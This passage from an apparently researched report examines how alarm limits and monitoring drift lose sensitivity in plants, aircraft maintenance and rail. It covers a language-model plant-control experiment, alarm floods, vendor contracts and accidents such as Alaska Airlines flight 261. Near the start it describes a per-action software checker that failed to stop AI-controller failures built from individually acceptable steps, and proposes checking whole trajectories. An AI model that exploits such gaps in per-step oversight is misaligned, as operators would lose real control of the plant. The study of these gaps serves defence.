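The best language models therefore matched the expert-designed controls. In the dangerous scenarios, Claude Sonnet-5 at high effort also stayed slightly further below the 3,000 kPa trip point, with an average peak pressure of 2,774 kPa compared with 2,797 kPa for the expert design. It did so by running the main feed about 19% lower. In this setting, the software reduced production in favour of safety, the opposite of what cost-minimising theory predicts for a system tuned for output. The safety checks did not explain the result, because the model also succeeded in all 39 episodes when Alhazmi removed them.

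The comparison with the basic controls overstates what the language model contributed. Alhazmi created the weak baseline by switching off protective features of a published control design, and the model could switch them back on. A simple table of rules, choosing from the same options, also kept the plant within its limits. The language model was much better at diagnosis, naming the correct cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the table did so in two. But the model could have up to 12 attempts per episode, and its diagnosis counted as correct if any of them was right.

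The main measure counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, just like a trip. That makes sense for a study of how to keep a plant running, but it rewards continued production even where stopping would be safer. The study did not test sensitivity drift, because it used only prearranged disturbances, with no artificial sensor or valve faults, and no one retrained the model or adjusted its alarms. The 39 successes also do not establish a very low failure rate. If the three runs of each scenario are treated as one case, 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 21% in similar scenarios.

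The three failures among the 156 language-model episodes are more relevant to plants that operate within permitted bands. In one, a model at low reasoning effort misdiagnosed a feed imbalance as a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 intervened unnecessarily, and in the third it abandoned a correct diagnosis. Both GLM-5.2 failures developed through a series of actions that were each acceptable on their own. The checking software assessed one action at a time and did not stop either series. Alhazmi suggests checking the whole trajectory instead. A plant would need to do the same to notice the combined effect of several approved changes to an alarm.

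At first, the summary that the model received showed how close the plant was to each safety limit but not how far the product was from its target. In one scenario, the model took no action in any of the three runs, and the product composition ended 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the deviation to the summary, the error fell to 0.2 points. If a summary left out an estimate of missed faults, a rising miss rate could go uncorrected in the same way.

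Alhazmi regards the model's low production as a default that could be changed by instructing it to restore throughput once the plant is safe. That instruction would be reasonable, but it would also introduce the pressure to produce that this experiment left out. Running the same scenarios with the instruction added would be a good test of whether the wider pressure margin remains.

### Operators, inspectors and rare faults

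None of these experiments measured how many flaws people miss or how they respond to alarms. Alhazmi compared the language model only with other control systems. He notes that an operator's knowledge of a particular plant is most valuable when the plant behaves differently from its model. At the pigment factory, employees looked at the sieve through a window every two hours, but dust often obscured the mesh. Laboratory tests of the pigment were accurate but took hours or days.

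The factory ran its new system alongside the manual checks, which could allow a fair comparison if enough tears occurred. If tears begin at random times, manual checks would find them after an average of one hour if no check missed a tear, or three hours if dust hid half of all tears at each check. Engineers could use the stored vibration data to establish when each tear began, then compare the system's own delays with these averages.

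Testing monitoring software alone does not show how well people work with it. Suppose the software misses 12% of flaws and an inspector working alone misses half. If the inspector stays equally careful after the software arrives, and their misses are statistically independent, 6% of flaws get past both. If the inspector comes to rely on the software and stops looking, 12% get through. To distinguish these outcomes, an experiment has to include inspectors working both with and without the software.

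Such experiments are difficult to run with realistic fault rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 4.1% to 11.6%, researchers would need about 200 flawed parts in each condition. If 1% of parts are flawed, each condition requires 20,000 parts, or about 28 hours of inspection at five seconds per part. If half the parts are flawed, 400 parts and about 33 minutes are enough, but inspectors then see a flaw every ten seconds instead of every eight minutes, which makes the job very different. Dividing the longer test among 28 inspectors for an hour each would keep the realistic rate, but it would not show how inspectors perform after months in the job.

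Artificial faults have a similar drawback, because engineers can add only the faults they have thought of. The ones in these studies were mostly abrupt or clear-cut, such as a slashed mesh, a filed tool or a reading well above its limit. Laboratory participants also have no late orders and no manager asking why the line has stopped. A direct test of sensitivity drift would measure the miss rate on a set of seeded faults, then repeat the same faults every month for a year while staff and software adjust their settings within the permitted band.

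## Observation and surveys of working plants

None of the field studies, surveys and company reports described here repeated a seeded-fault test in this way or otherwise tracked effective sensitivity over time. They measured things that affect it, such as alarm settings, the number of alarms each operator faces and how early software flagged a few particular failures. Most concern ordinary alarm systems, not machine learning, and none followed an optical inspection line after staff had loosened its limits.

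### Settings that differ from the record

Control Engineering's *Who's changing settings on your instrumentation?* describes a second-hand report that a well-known oil, gas and petrochemical company surveyed the instruments in one of its plants and found many with settings that differed from those in the control system's database. The company found that operators commonly went into the plant with a hand-held device and adjusted the instruments themselves. Because the account is anonymous and second-hand, it is weak evidence of how widespread the practice is.

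The article opens with a pressure sensor that keeps reaching its alarm limit until an operator shifts its readings slightly to silence the alarm. If the shift lowers every reading by 0.2 bar, an alarm set at 10 bar will sound only when the true pressure reaches 10.2 bar. The company found its discrepancies because it checked the instruments as well as the database.

*Securing the Control System against Improper Change after Alarm Rationalization* (Lehman and Roachell, 2008) reports that staff at Chevron Phillips Chemical had been used to changing alarm settings "as they saw fit". The company worked out a proper setting for every alarm and then locked the system against unauthorised changes. The lock created operational problems that staff had to solve. Such a lock prevents informal changes, but it would not stop software that has permission to adjust a limit within its band.

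An auditor checking alarm and interlock settings needs independent limits to compare them with. According to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, some sites document only one set of limits, and it is often unclear whether these mark normal operation or the point at which operation becomes unsafe. Other sites cite their alarm and interlock settings as the limits. There, an auditor would be comparing the settings with themselves, so an alarm setting that staff had moved too far would still pass.

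### Alarm limits compared with plant history

Alarm limits can also be compared with the plant's own past readings. *The Role of Process History in Reducing False Alarms* (Mahoney, Koltsova and Brooks, 2016) does this for several process units, using up to a year of data. It reports that often 10–30% of alarm limits are so far from normal operation that the alarms never sound. This figure is a software vendor's general estimate, not a survey result.

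Alarm reports don't reveal limits set so far from normal operation that their alarms never sound. A few of these limits are reasonable. For example, if operators would have to interrupt the process to change a filter, there may be no point in warning them before the filter needs changing. But Mahoney and colleagues argue that most such limits should move closer to normal operation, to give operators more time to respond. Using plant data to set limits can therefore make alarms more sensitive as well as less sensitive.

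An alarm can also be useless because it is always on. In one unit, at least four readings were beyond their limits for an entire year. One of the limits had been designed for a heat-recovery method that the plant used only briefly, during commissioning. An alarm that is already on cannot warn that conditions have worsened, so its effective sensitivity is close to zero even though it is enabled and has an approved limit.

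Another example, of two air coolers, shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms in a working plant. Each cooler has a high-temperature alarm meant to tell operators when its fan has stopped. Engineers set one alarm just above the highest normal temperature, so it misses a stopped fan when conditions are cool. They set the other below the lowest temperature seen with a stopped fan, so it often sounds when the fan is running. No fixed temperature limit works well here, so Mahoney and colleagues recommend measuring heat loss across the cooler or comparing its temperature with that of the surrounding air, which would improve detection without exchanging one kind of error for the other.

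They generally favour placing limits at the edge of normal operation, after removing trips, shutdowns and other abnormal periods from the data. An engineer still has to examine each case. On one reactor bypass, the temperature alarm was on almost all the time, and operators had ignored it for years. The alarm was meant to prevent chemicals from condensing when the bypass opened, and the review found that the limit was correct and that the plant had a serious maintenance problem. Software that fitted limits to recorded operation would probably have moved this limit until the alarm stopped.

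### How many alarms operators face

In the largest plant study here, *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) collected 90 monthly data sets from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mainly in North America. A guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) recommends less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and about a third of the consoles achieved this.

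| Where | Average alarms per 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation for steady operation | Less than 1 |
| 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles | 2.3 |
| Earlier survey by Britain's Health and Safety Executive | About 5 |
| Two large cruise ships | 13 and 17.5 |

The console average is probably too low for the industry as a whole, because better consoles were over-represented, as the companies acknowledged. However, it includes start-ups and upsets, when alarms are more frequent than in steady operation.

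Averages also hide bursts of alarms. At 24 of the 37 consoles, more than 100 alarms occurred in at least one ten-minute period. Earlier research, based on videos of operators in a realistic simulator, suggested that a person needs about a minute to respond to each alarm during such a burst. An operator could therefore respond to about ten of the 100 alarms within the ten minutes, and would respond late or not at all to the other 90, even if they were correctly set.

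The cruise-ship figures come from Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025), which covers 11 ships, more than 2,000 days and 40 million alarm events. Engine control rooms resemble plant control rooms in some ways, but their equipment and staffing differ. The Maritime Executive's *LR Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Solved with Clear Safety Benefits* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the ships stayed below 30 alarms an hour, five times the EEMUA figure.

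During one cruise ship's departure, a researcher saw the watchkeeper silence 34 of 42 alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. The system had recorded 106 alarms. The watchkeeper had either overlooked the others, because several sounded at once, or had silenced them earlier without acknowledging them. On this system, an alarm silenced without being acknowledged did not sound again, so a real hazard that arose later would be missed even if the alarm limit were perfectly chosen.

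ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes similar behaviour at a chemical plant, where old alarms often filled three or four pages of the summary screen and operators came to ignore alarms. Giving important alarms a high priority helps only if few alarms have that priority. In a dissertation on one company's alarm data, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the limit in industry standards.

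### Reducing alarms without loosening limits

A plant can often reduce false alarms by repairing their causes. On the ships, the ten most frequent alarms produced nearly 39% of the total on average. One cruise ship's crew addressed its ten most frequent alarms and cut all alarms by 21% in the first week, equivalent to about 102,000 alarms over six months. Further work eliminated about 122,000 more. A second ship cut its alarms by 32% in seven days. Lloyd's Register often traced the nuisance alarms to poor commissioning, badly tuned processes and instrument problems, which marine engineers could correct without the manufacturers' help.

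These large improvements came from simple work and are the best field evidence here that a plant can reduce alarm flooding without losing sensitivity. But the first ship's figures imply that about 60 alarms an hour remained. Lloyd's Register counted alarms but not missed hazards, so the safety benefit is likely but unmeasured.

Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues reviewed the measures that researchers and companies use for alarm systems in *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* (2021). They found a strong bias towards measuring quantity and warned that it could lead to excessive cuts in alarms. They also assessed the alarms on a refinery's alkylation unit before and after a formal review, looking at how informative the alarms were and whether operators could act on them. This is a better test than counting alarms, but an informative alarm can still sound too late or miss some faults.

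### Predictive maintenance in service

The trade magazine Pumps & Systems published two cases from VROC AI, a company that sells predictive-maintenance software. The first was a boiler feed pump at a 200-megawatt coal-fired power station in Australia. In early April the software flagged falling flow and a rising bearing temperature, and the bearing later failed. The station used the warning to have another pump ready, which saved an estimated $150,000. The software therefore helped keep the station running but did not prevent the failure. A spare for the hot solvent pump described earlier would also protect output, but it would not stop a leak from the failing pump.

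The second case, on a floating oil and gas production vessel in the North Sea, comes closer to showing a safety benefit. VROC AI trained models on two years of data from more than 30,000 sensor tags. The models flagged the first failure on one pump, a leaking mechanical seal, five days in advance, and the crew switched to another pump before the seal failed. VROC AI argues that a fixed limit set high enough to avoid false alarms often gives a warning only shortly before a failure.

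The vendor chose both cases and gave neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate. Flagging one failure out of one is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%, at 95% confidence. A useful follow-up would list every failure on the monitored pumps over several years, including those the software missed.

Aircraft operators use similar services on a larger scale, but public results are just as limited. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft*, the manufacturer Safran monitored more than 600,000 flights at ten airlines during two years of development and testing. Safran said the work showed operational benefits, but its announcement gave no figures for delays or downtime.

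Boeing says it has changed the logic and frequency of alerts in its monitoring service, and adjusted them to customers' preferences, to reduce clutter. If the new settings suppress a useful alert, airlines may never learn about it. Boeing's researchers also dismantle some components after inspections find signs of deterioration, which can confirm whether the damage is real.

### Contracts that limit the vendor's loss

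Maintenance contracts can give a vendor less reason than its customer to avoid misses. According to National Law Review's May 2026 analysis of contracts for car-parts suppliers, vendors typically limit their liability to the fees paid, often a single year's subscription. Most contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as lost production and penalties for late delivery. A supplier that replaces parts less often or ends routine replacement, as in the hydraulic-seal example earlier, relies more on the vendor's product, even though the vendor loses little if it fails.

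Suppose a missed failure costs the plant $2 million, a false alarm costs it $2,000 and the vendor's liability is capped at its $60,000 fee. A miss then costs the plant as much as 1,000 false alarms, while the vendor loses at most the cost of 30. In the earlier bearing example with a base rate of 1%, the plant's costs give a limit of 0.73, which misses 1.2% of faulty bearings. A vendor that weighed its own capped loss against the plant's cost of false alarms would choose a limit of 1.90, which misses 13.5%.

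This calculation shows that vendors have an incentive to tune software this way, but the National Law Review article gives no evidence that they do, and its failure scenario is hypothetical. Vendors may also care about damage to their reputation, which a contract cannot cap. The article advises suppliers to negotiate a performance warranty that defines accuracy in terms suited to their plants. A warranty based on the share of real failures caught, with a minimum warning time, would bring the vendor's interests much closer to the plant's.

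### An AI controller at a chemical plant

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses software to control part of a distillation process at its Yokkaichi plant. The software runs a tower that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of rubber. The control company Yokogawa supplied the system, which uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

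Engineers first trained the software on a simulation of the plant. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months, entering the accepted ones by hand, before the software began to control the valves directly. Rule-based limits restrict what it can do, and the plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remain active. Operators can also switch the software off and return to conventional control. This arrangement closely follows the advice to keep safety trips separate from machine learning.

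The companies report that in early 2022 the software ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) states that the system remained stable for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40% compared with manual control. According to an ENEOS manager, by 2026 the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

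Four years without a problem is good evidence of reliable everyday control but much weaker evidence about rare hazards, because the true rate could still be as high as one problem every 16 months, at 95% confidence. Yokogawa also says the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. If nobody retrained the model, the plant avoided the risks of retraining described earlier, but engineers would still have needed to check that the model suited the modified plant.

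Yokogawa claims the system improved safety by removing manual inputs, which reduced operators' stress and helped prevent errors. The claim is plausible, since adjustments every 15 minutes add up to about 35,000 a year. But neither account compares the number of errors, alarms or interlock activations before and after the change. Operators may also become less practised at manual control. This matters because ENEOS still relies on people to take over if the software fails, and it sees the retirement of experienced staff as a problem.

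Both accounts also omit the tower's operating margin. Steadier control can produce savings without reducing this margin, but it also lets a plant run closer to a limit. Suppose an interlock acts when the level reaches 80%, and the level normally averages 64% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If software halves the variation, the plant could raise the average to 72% without making ordinary fluctuations more likely to reach the interlock. But if an outlet blocked and the level rose from its average by two points a minute, operators would have four minutes instead of eight to deal with the blockage before the interlock acted. ENEOS could check whether the margin had shrunk by comparing the levels recorded before and after the software took over.

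The reward determines whether preserving such a margin improves the software's score. In Yokogawa's announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology calls the design of the reward the key to reinforcement learning. His favourable assessment of the project is not independent, because his institute and Yokogawa developed the algorithm together, as Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* reports. The published descriptions list the system's aims as stable levels, product quality and heat recovery, but do not give their weights.

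### What engineers and operators report

Surveys can reveal informal practices that plant records leave out. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) describes a study in which researchers from Lloyd's Register collected questionnaires from 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships, interviewed them and spent up to 14 days on board some of the ships. The watchkeepers generally found their alarm systems usable, but the study concluded that the alarms' design took too little account of human limitations, which reduced trust and led to behaviour that could compromise safety.

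The sample is small, and it is probably not representative because it includes only ships whose owners agreed to take part. Owners of ships with badly managed alarms may have been less willing to do so. Watchkeepers might also have been cautious with researchers from an organisation that sets technical rules for ships, although their answers were anonymous.

Even honest answers can be inaccurate. For example, people who have stopped noticing most alarms are poor judges of how many there are. On one cruise ship, engineering officers estimated that they received 22 alarms an hour, while the records showed 105.

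There is less evidence from process plants, and it is older. Reising and Montgomery cite an informal survey of 20 refining and petrochemical companies at a 2001 meeting of Honeywell customers. Six said they were doing quite a bit about alarm management, ten were just starting and four were doing little or nothing. Companies that attend a supplier's meeting may well be more interested in alarm management than others, so the survey could overstate the industry's progress.

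Both surveys covered alarm management, not how engineers tune or monitor machine-learning models. The most relevant finding on production pressure is that repairing the ships' alarms required determined senior managers who gave crews enough time and resources. Researchers could survey factory engineers on how often they loosen a limit to keep a line running, and compare their answers with the log of changes.

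## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators can sometimes use years of task cards, approvals and witness statements to date each step that weakened a protection. They did this for Alaska Airlines flight 261, the crash behind Dekker's account of drift into failure. On 31 January 2000 the aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board.

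In *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots lost control because the threads of a nut had worn down and then sheared off. A threaded rod called a jackscrew turns inside this nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that holds the nose at the right angle, and no other part could take over when the nut failed.

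Two maintenance tasks protected the nut. Greasing slowed the wear, and a periodic check measured the play between nut and screw. Mechanics had to replace the assembly if the play exceeded 0.040 inches, about a millimetre. This safety threshold stayed the same while the airline changed how often the play was measured.

### How the intervals grew

| Date | Greasing interval (flight hours) | Wear-check interval (flight hours) |
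|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| March 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months, about 6,400 |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months |
| April 1996 | 1,600 | 30 months, about 9,550 |
| July 1996 | 8 months, about 2,550 | 30 months, about 9,550 |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

Some of these extensions were side effects of other changes. From 1988 mechanics greased the jackscrew at every eighth A check, a routine light inspection. The airline lengthened the gap between A checks from 125 hours to 150 and then 200, which raised the greasing interval from 1,000 hours to 1,600. The wear check took place at every second C check, a much heavier inspection, so its interval also changed whenever the C check interval did.

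Replacing flight hours with calendar months allowed even more flying between wear checks. In 1988, 13 months of service meant about 3,200 flight hours, but by 1996 the airline was flying its aircraft about 29% more each month. At that rate, the 26-month interval between checks came to about 8,300 hours. The manufacturer recommended a check every 30 months or every 7,000 to 7,200 hours, whichever came first, so heavier flying alone had taken the airline past the recommended hours. Extending the interval to 30 months added about 1,300 more hours.

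The 1996 change extended the interval between wear checks by 15% in calendar time, to match the manufacturer's calendar limit. In flight hours, however, the interval was about 49% longer than in 1988 (*Safety Recommendation* (2003), the NTSB's letter to the regulator, gives 55%). Alaska Airlines was the only US carrier whose wear check had no limit in hours.

### Who approved the extensions

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the longer C-check interval in 1996. In support, the airline had submitted the maintenance histories of five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40. It had not considered the wear check separately, although it did identify two other tasks that needed shorter intervals. The NTSB objected that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the lack of significant past jackscrew problems as enough reason to check less often.

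Five aircraft are too few to reliably reveal an uncommon problem. After the crash, investigators found badly worn jackscrews on three of the airline's aircraft, including the one that crashed. If three of 40 aircraft had been in that condition in 1996, a random sample of five would have included none of them about two-thirds of the time.

An FAA inspector also accepted the 1996 greasing interval. The airline justified it by citing the manufacturer's latest recommendation, which allowed 3,600 hours. The industry group that developed that figure had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change. The NTSB could not establish what justification, if any, the airline had offered for its extensions in 1988, 1991 and 1994.

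In September 1991 McDonnell Douglas repeated its advice to grease the jackscrew every 600 hours, and the NTSB confirmed that the airline's maintenance department had received the letter. The airline was greasing every 1,200 hours at the time, and three years later it extended the interval to 1,600 hours. Comparing each new interval with the original one before approving it, as SINTEF requires for proof tests, would have exposed the gap.

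The airline's reliability programme, authorised in 1995, also let it lengthen the interval between periodic checks by up to 10% without FAA approval, provided that it could produce supporting data on request. Because the 10% applied to the current interval, eight such extensions would more than double the original. The jackscrew extensions were all larger than 10%, so this rule does not explain them.

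### A reading at the limit

On 27 September 1997 a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inches of play on the aircraft that later crashed. The inspector called for a new nut. He later told investigators that the reading was right at the limit and the next check was two years away. Shift notes from the next two days record a search for parts, with "PANIC" in brackets, and a warning that Tuesday's departure "looks doubtful".

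On 30 September a lead mechanic crossed out the replacement because 0.040 inches was within the work card's limit, and ordered a new measurement. Five repeats gave 0.033 inches. The aircraft left early on 2 October. The notes show time pressure but do not prove that it influenced the decision, because the mechanic explained it by saying that the reading complied.

Both readings complied with the limit, but they were too high given the time until the next check. Engineers expected a nut to wear by 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours, or 0.005 inches over the 1985 interval of 5,000 hours and nearly 0.010 inches over the 1996 interval of 9,550 hours. A nut would therefore stay within the limit until the next check only if its wear measured no more than 0.035 inches under the 1985 interval, or about 0.030 under the 1996 one. A reading of 0.033 was acceptable under the earlier interval but too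 high under the later one. Lengthening the interval had reduced the limit's effective sensitivity, although its nominal value was unchanged.

The actual wear was much faster. According to the NTSB's study, the threads begin to slide over each other at about 0.093 inches. To go from either reading to that point in the nearly 9,000 hours before the crash, the nut must have worn by about 0.006 or 0.007 inches per 1,000 hours. If it wore steadily, a check at 7,200 hours would have found about 0.08 inches, twice the limit. In 1967, Douglas had already recorded similar rates, 0.0056 to 0.0073 inches per 1,000 hours, on six jackscrews from an earlier model with the same system.

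The measurement was also unreliable. The NTSB found that errors in the wear check could reach 0.030 inches in either direction. It concluded that the airline had used a home-made version of the tool that loads the stabiliser during the check. In tests, tools made by the airline sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inches lower than Boeing's. The airline maintained that it had used a Douglas tool in 1997, and the NTSB could not determine whether the tool had affected the result.

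### Approved changes and broken rules

Separating what the airline had permission to do from what it did wrong gives a mixed picture.

| Decision or action | Did it break a rule? |
|---|---|
| Greasing every 8 months | No. An FAA inspector accepted it, and it was below the manufacturer's latest limit. |
| Checking wear every 30 months | No. The FAA approved it, although it exceeded the recommended flight hours. |
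| Keeping the nut in 1997 | No. Both readings were within the limit. |
| Greasing the jackscrew | Yes. Mechanics missed at least one greasing or did it badly. |
| Changing to a different grease | Yes. Required signatures were missing, but the NTSB did not find that the grease played a part. |
| Using a home-made tool for the wear check | It did not meet Boeing's specifications, and its effect on the reading is unknown. |

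Dekker's remark that nobody violated a rule is correct about the wear-check interval, although the NTSB called exceeding the recommended hours a poor decision. The remark would be wrong about the accident as a whole. The mechanic who last greased the jackscrew thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing estimated 4.5 person-hours. When asked how he judged whether he was doing it properly and when to stop pumping, he replied, "I don't." The FAA adds in *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* that dry residue had blocked the passage that carries grease to the threads.

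The approved changes made these mistakes more dangerous. One missed greasing leaves the nut on old grease for 1,000 hours when the interval is 500 hours, and for 5,100 hours when it is 2,550. Between the 1997 wear check and the crash, mechanics were due to grease the jackscrew only three times, whereas the 1987 interval would have required about 17 greasings. The longer wear-check interval also removed the inspection that should have caught the wear. The NTSB therefore named insufficient greasing as the cause of the wear, and listed both interval extensions and the FAA's approval of them as contributing factors.

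*NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (Seattle Times, 2002) quotes the NTSB's acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, as saying that the FAA had "failed miserably". The board also found that FAA surveillance of the airline had been deficient for several years. An auditor who relied on FAA approval as proof that the intervals were safe would have repeated the regulator's mistake.

The clearest evidence of production pressure comes from the day of the crash, too late to have affected the maintenance. The jackscrew had jammed, and the captain wanted to land at Los Angeles instead of continuing to San Francisco. The NTSB concluded that the airline's dispatchers appeared to have tried to persuade the crew to continue, but the captain decided to divert.

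### Another airline with the same interval

The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) provides the best evidence against blaming the greasing interval alone. Inspections after the crash found reportable problems, from grit in the grease to excessive wear, on 22 aircraft nationwide. Six belonged to Alaska Airlines, which had 34 aircraft of this type. US Airways also greased its jackscrews every 2,500 hours or so, but had no reportable problems on 62 aircraft.

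If aircraft in both fleets had been equally likely to have a problem, all six aircraft with problems would have been in Alaska's fleet by chance only about once in 700 cases. Something other than the interval must have differed, plausibly the quality of the greasing. The comparison doesn't show that the long interval was safe, because an interval has to allow for fewer missed greasings in a fleet with careful mechanics.

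The same reasoning applies to the wear check, whose interval has to suit a nut that mechanics have greased badly. At the wear rate inferred for flight 261, such a nut would fail after about 9,000 flight hours, which is less than the 9,550 hours between checks. A well-greased nut hardly needs the check, because at the expected rate of wear, one at the 0.040-inch limit would take another 53,000 hours to reach 0.093 inches.

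After the crash the FAA required a check every 2,000 hours, but the NTSB doubted that this was often enough. Grit had worn one Hawaiian Airlines jackscrew by 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours. The NTSB therefore recommended an interval that gives at least two chances to find excessive wear before it becomes potentially catastrophic. A nut that has just passed at 0.040 inches would then need checking at least every 4,500 hours at the wear rate on flight 261, or every 1,770 hours at the Hawaiian rate.

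The NTSB also wanted a design in which stripped threads could not cause a crash. It argued that maintenance alone is not enough where one failure can be catastrophic and a practical alternative exists. A factory with an independent trip on a dangerous machine already has such an alternative, so a missed alarm there is less likely to end in disaster.

### Helicopter gearboxes in the North Sea

However often a part is monitored, someone still has to act on the results. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes a system that records gearbox vibration in flight on helicopters over the North Sea. Operators usually transfer the data to a computer on the ground each day. Software then builds a basic signature for each component and tracks its trend. Some signatures have thresholds, and the software alerts the ground crew when a signature rises above its threshold.

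The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 2/2014* (2014) records that two Super Puma helicopters ditched in the North Sea in 2012, one east of Aberdeen on 10 May and the other south-west of Shetland on 22 October. The AAIB's *G-CHCN Safety Recommendation Document* explains that in both cases a shaft in the main gearbox broke, which stopped the oil pumps. A fatigue crack had grown from a small corrosion pit in each shaft. Everyone reached the liferafts, and there were no serious injuries.

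The shaft in the first helicopter had flown only 167 hours since new. At six flying hours a day, that is about four weeks, so a daily download would have given the operator fewer than 30 sets of data over the shaft's life. An alert based on a long baseline might have little healthy data to draw on, and one that needed several high readings in a row would use up days of a short lead time.

The maintenance procedure that follows an alert can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose that vibration from a growing crack crosses the threshold two days before the shaft breaks. A rule that grounds the helicopter until an engineer has inspected the gearbox would prevent the failure. A rule that permits another 25 flying hours under close watch would not, even if engineers followed it exactly, because at six flying hours a day the shaft would break after 12.

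The ditchings show how quickly a serious fault can develop in a nearly new part. The AAIB identified the causes as corrosion and fatigue, so the ditchings are not in themselves evidence that anyone had loosened an alert level. But an operator who sets alert levels from the record of older shafts, or who lets crews keep flying after an alert because earlier alerts were harmless, may be relying on experience of faults that developed more slowly.

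### Alarms on the Washington Metro

On 22 June 2009, a Metro train in Washington, D.C., ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, and emergency services took 52 to hospital. In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the NTSB investigated a failure of the equipment that detects trains.

Metro's tracks are divided into electrical circuits that detect trains. The control system uses these circuits to send each train a speed command that keeps it apart from the others. According to the NTSB, faulty circuit modules kept the system from detecting the stopped train. Tyson (2010) writes in the Washington Post that the system then directed the second train towards the stopped one at full speed.

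This fault led to a collision because the first train was moving slowly. According to the board's findings, reproduced in the forum thread *ntsb hearing on ft totten*, its operator was driving manually at well below the authorised speed. When the system stopped detecting the train and sent a speed command of zero, the train stopped inside the faulty circuit. This implies that a faster train might have rolled through and been detected again on the next circuit. The dangerous fault could therefore have persisted without causing an accident, as a worn bearing can in a lightly loaded pump.

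The control centre did receive alarms about track circuits, but far too many. Tyson reports that circuit problems set off thousands each week and that staff were not acknowledging them. Even 2,000 a week is one every five minutes, twice the rate that EEMUA recommends for all of an operator's alarms. The NTSB found that controllers could not have been expected to notice the coming collision. The other alarms had reduced the relevant alarm's effective sensitivity without anyone raising a limit.

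Switching off the alarms would have put fewer alerts on controllers' screens but would not have improved train detection. Metro had a better remedy in a test for track circuits that had stopped detecting trains. It developed the test after a near-crash at Rosslyn in 2005 but did not introduce it widely. Two work crews had been at the Fort Totten site in the five days before the collision. According to Tyson's account of the NTSB's findings, the test would have shown them that the circuit was not detecting trains.

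This case resembles approved drift less than flight 261 does. The controllers did not acknowledge alarms, which was understandable given their impossible workload, and Metro's failure to put its own test into wider use was an organisational lapse. The NTSB also blamed ineffective oversight by Metro's board of directors and by a regional committee that lacked the necessary authority. The FAA had the authority to refuse Alaska Airlines' extensions but approved them.

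### Investigating software that learns

These two cases show which records investigators would need after an accident involving learning software. The NTSB could reconstruct 15 years of jackscrew intervals because the airline had kept dated maintenance records, but two sets of shift notes from the crucial wear check were missing. Neither the jackscrew limit nor the Metro's track circuits depended on machine learning, so the cases cannot show that learning software repeats the pattern.

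For an alarm controlled by software, an investigator would need the model that was running at the time, its alarm threshold, the scores it gave and the data it was trained on. Suppose a pump bearing fails on Thursday without an alarm, because the model scored it 0.6 and the threshold was 0.7. On Sunday the software automatically retrains on data that include the failure, and overwrites the old model. When investigators replay the recording on Tuesday, the new model gives the same bearing 0.8, and they might wrongly conclude that an alarm sounded and the operator ignored it.

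Many plants may keep old versions of their safety thresholds for ordinary engineering reasons or because a law or contract requires it. Where they do not, the report on an accident caused by threshold drift is likely to record a worn bearing or an operator's mistake instead, and a search of incident databases for drifting thresholds will miss it. Finding no such cases would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred. Counting every unexplained failure near a learning system as evidence of drift would also be wrong.

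Accident reports cannot show how often such failures occur, but the jackscrew inspections also covered aircraft that had not crashed, which allowed the comparison with US Airways. After a serious miss by monitoring software, a regulator or supplier could similarly run the same set of seeded faults at every plant that uses the software and compare the miss rates with how far each plant has moved its settings.

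## What engineering standards require

Alaska Airlines lengthened its jackscrew maintenance intervals, apparently without rechecking the assumptions behind the original ones. Process-industry standards require plants to check such assumptions, but mainly for equipment that performs a safety function. Ordinary alarms and maintenance models are usually not in that group, and the standards that cover them are less demanding.

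### From a hazard analysis to a trip point

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC (2016) describes IEC 61511 as the process industry's version of IEC 61508. According to the scope reproduced by GlobalSpec, IEC 61511 requires a hazard and risk analysis that defines what each safety function must do and how reliable it must be.

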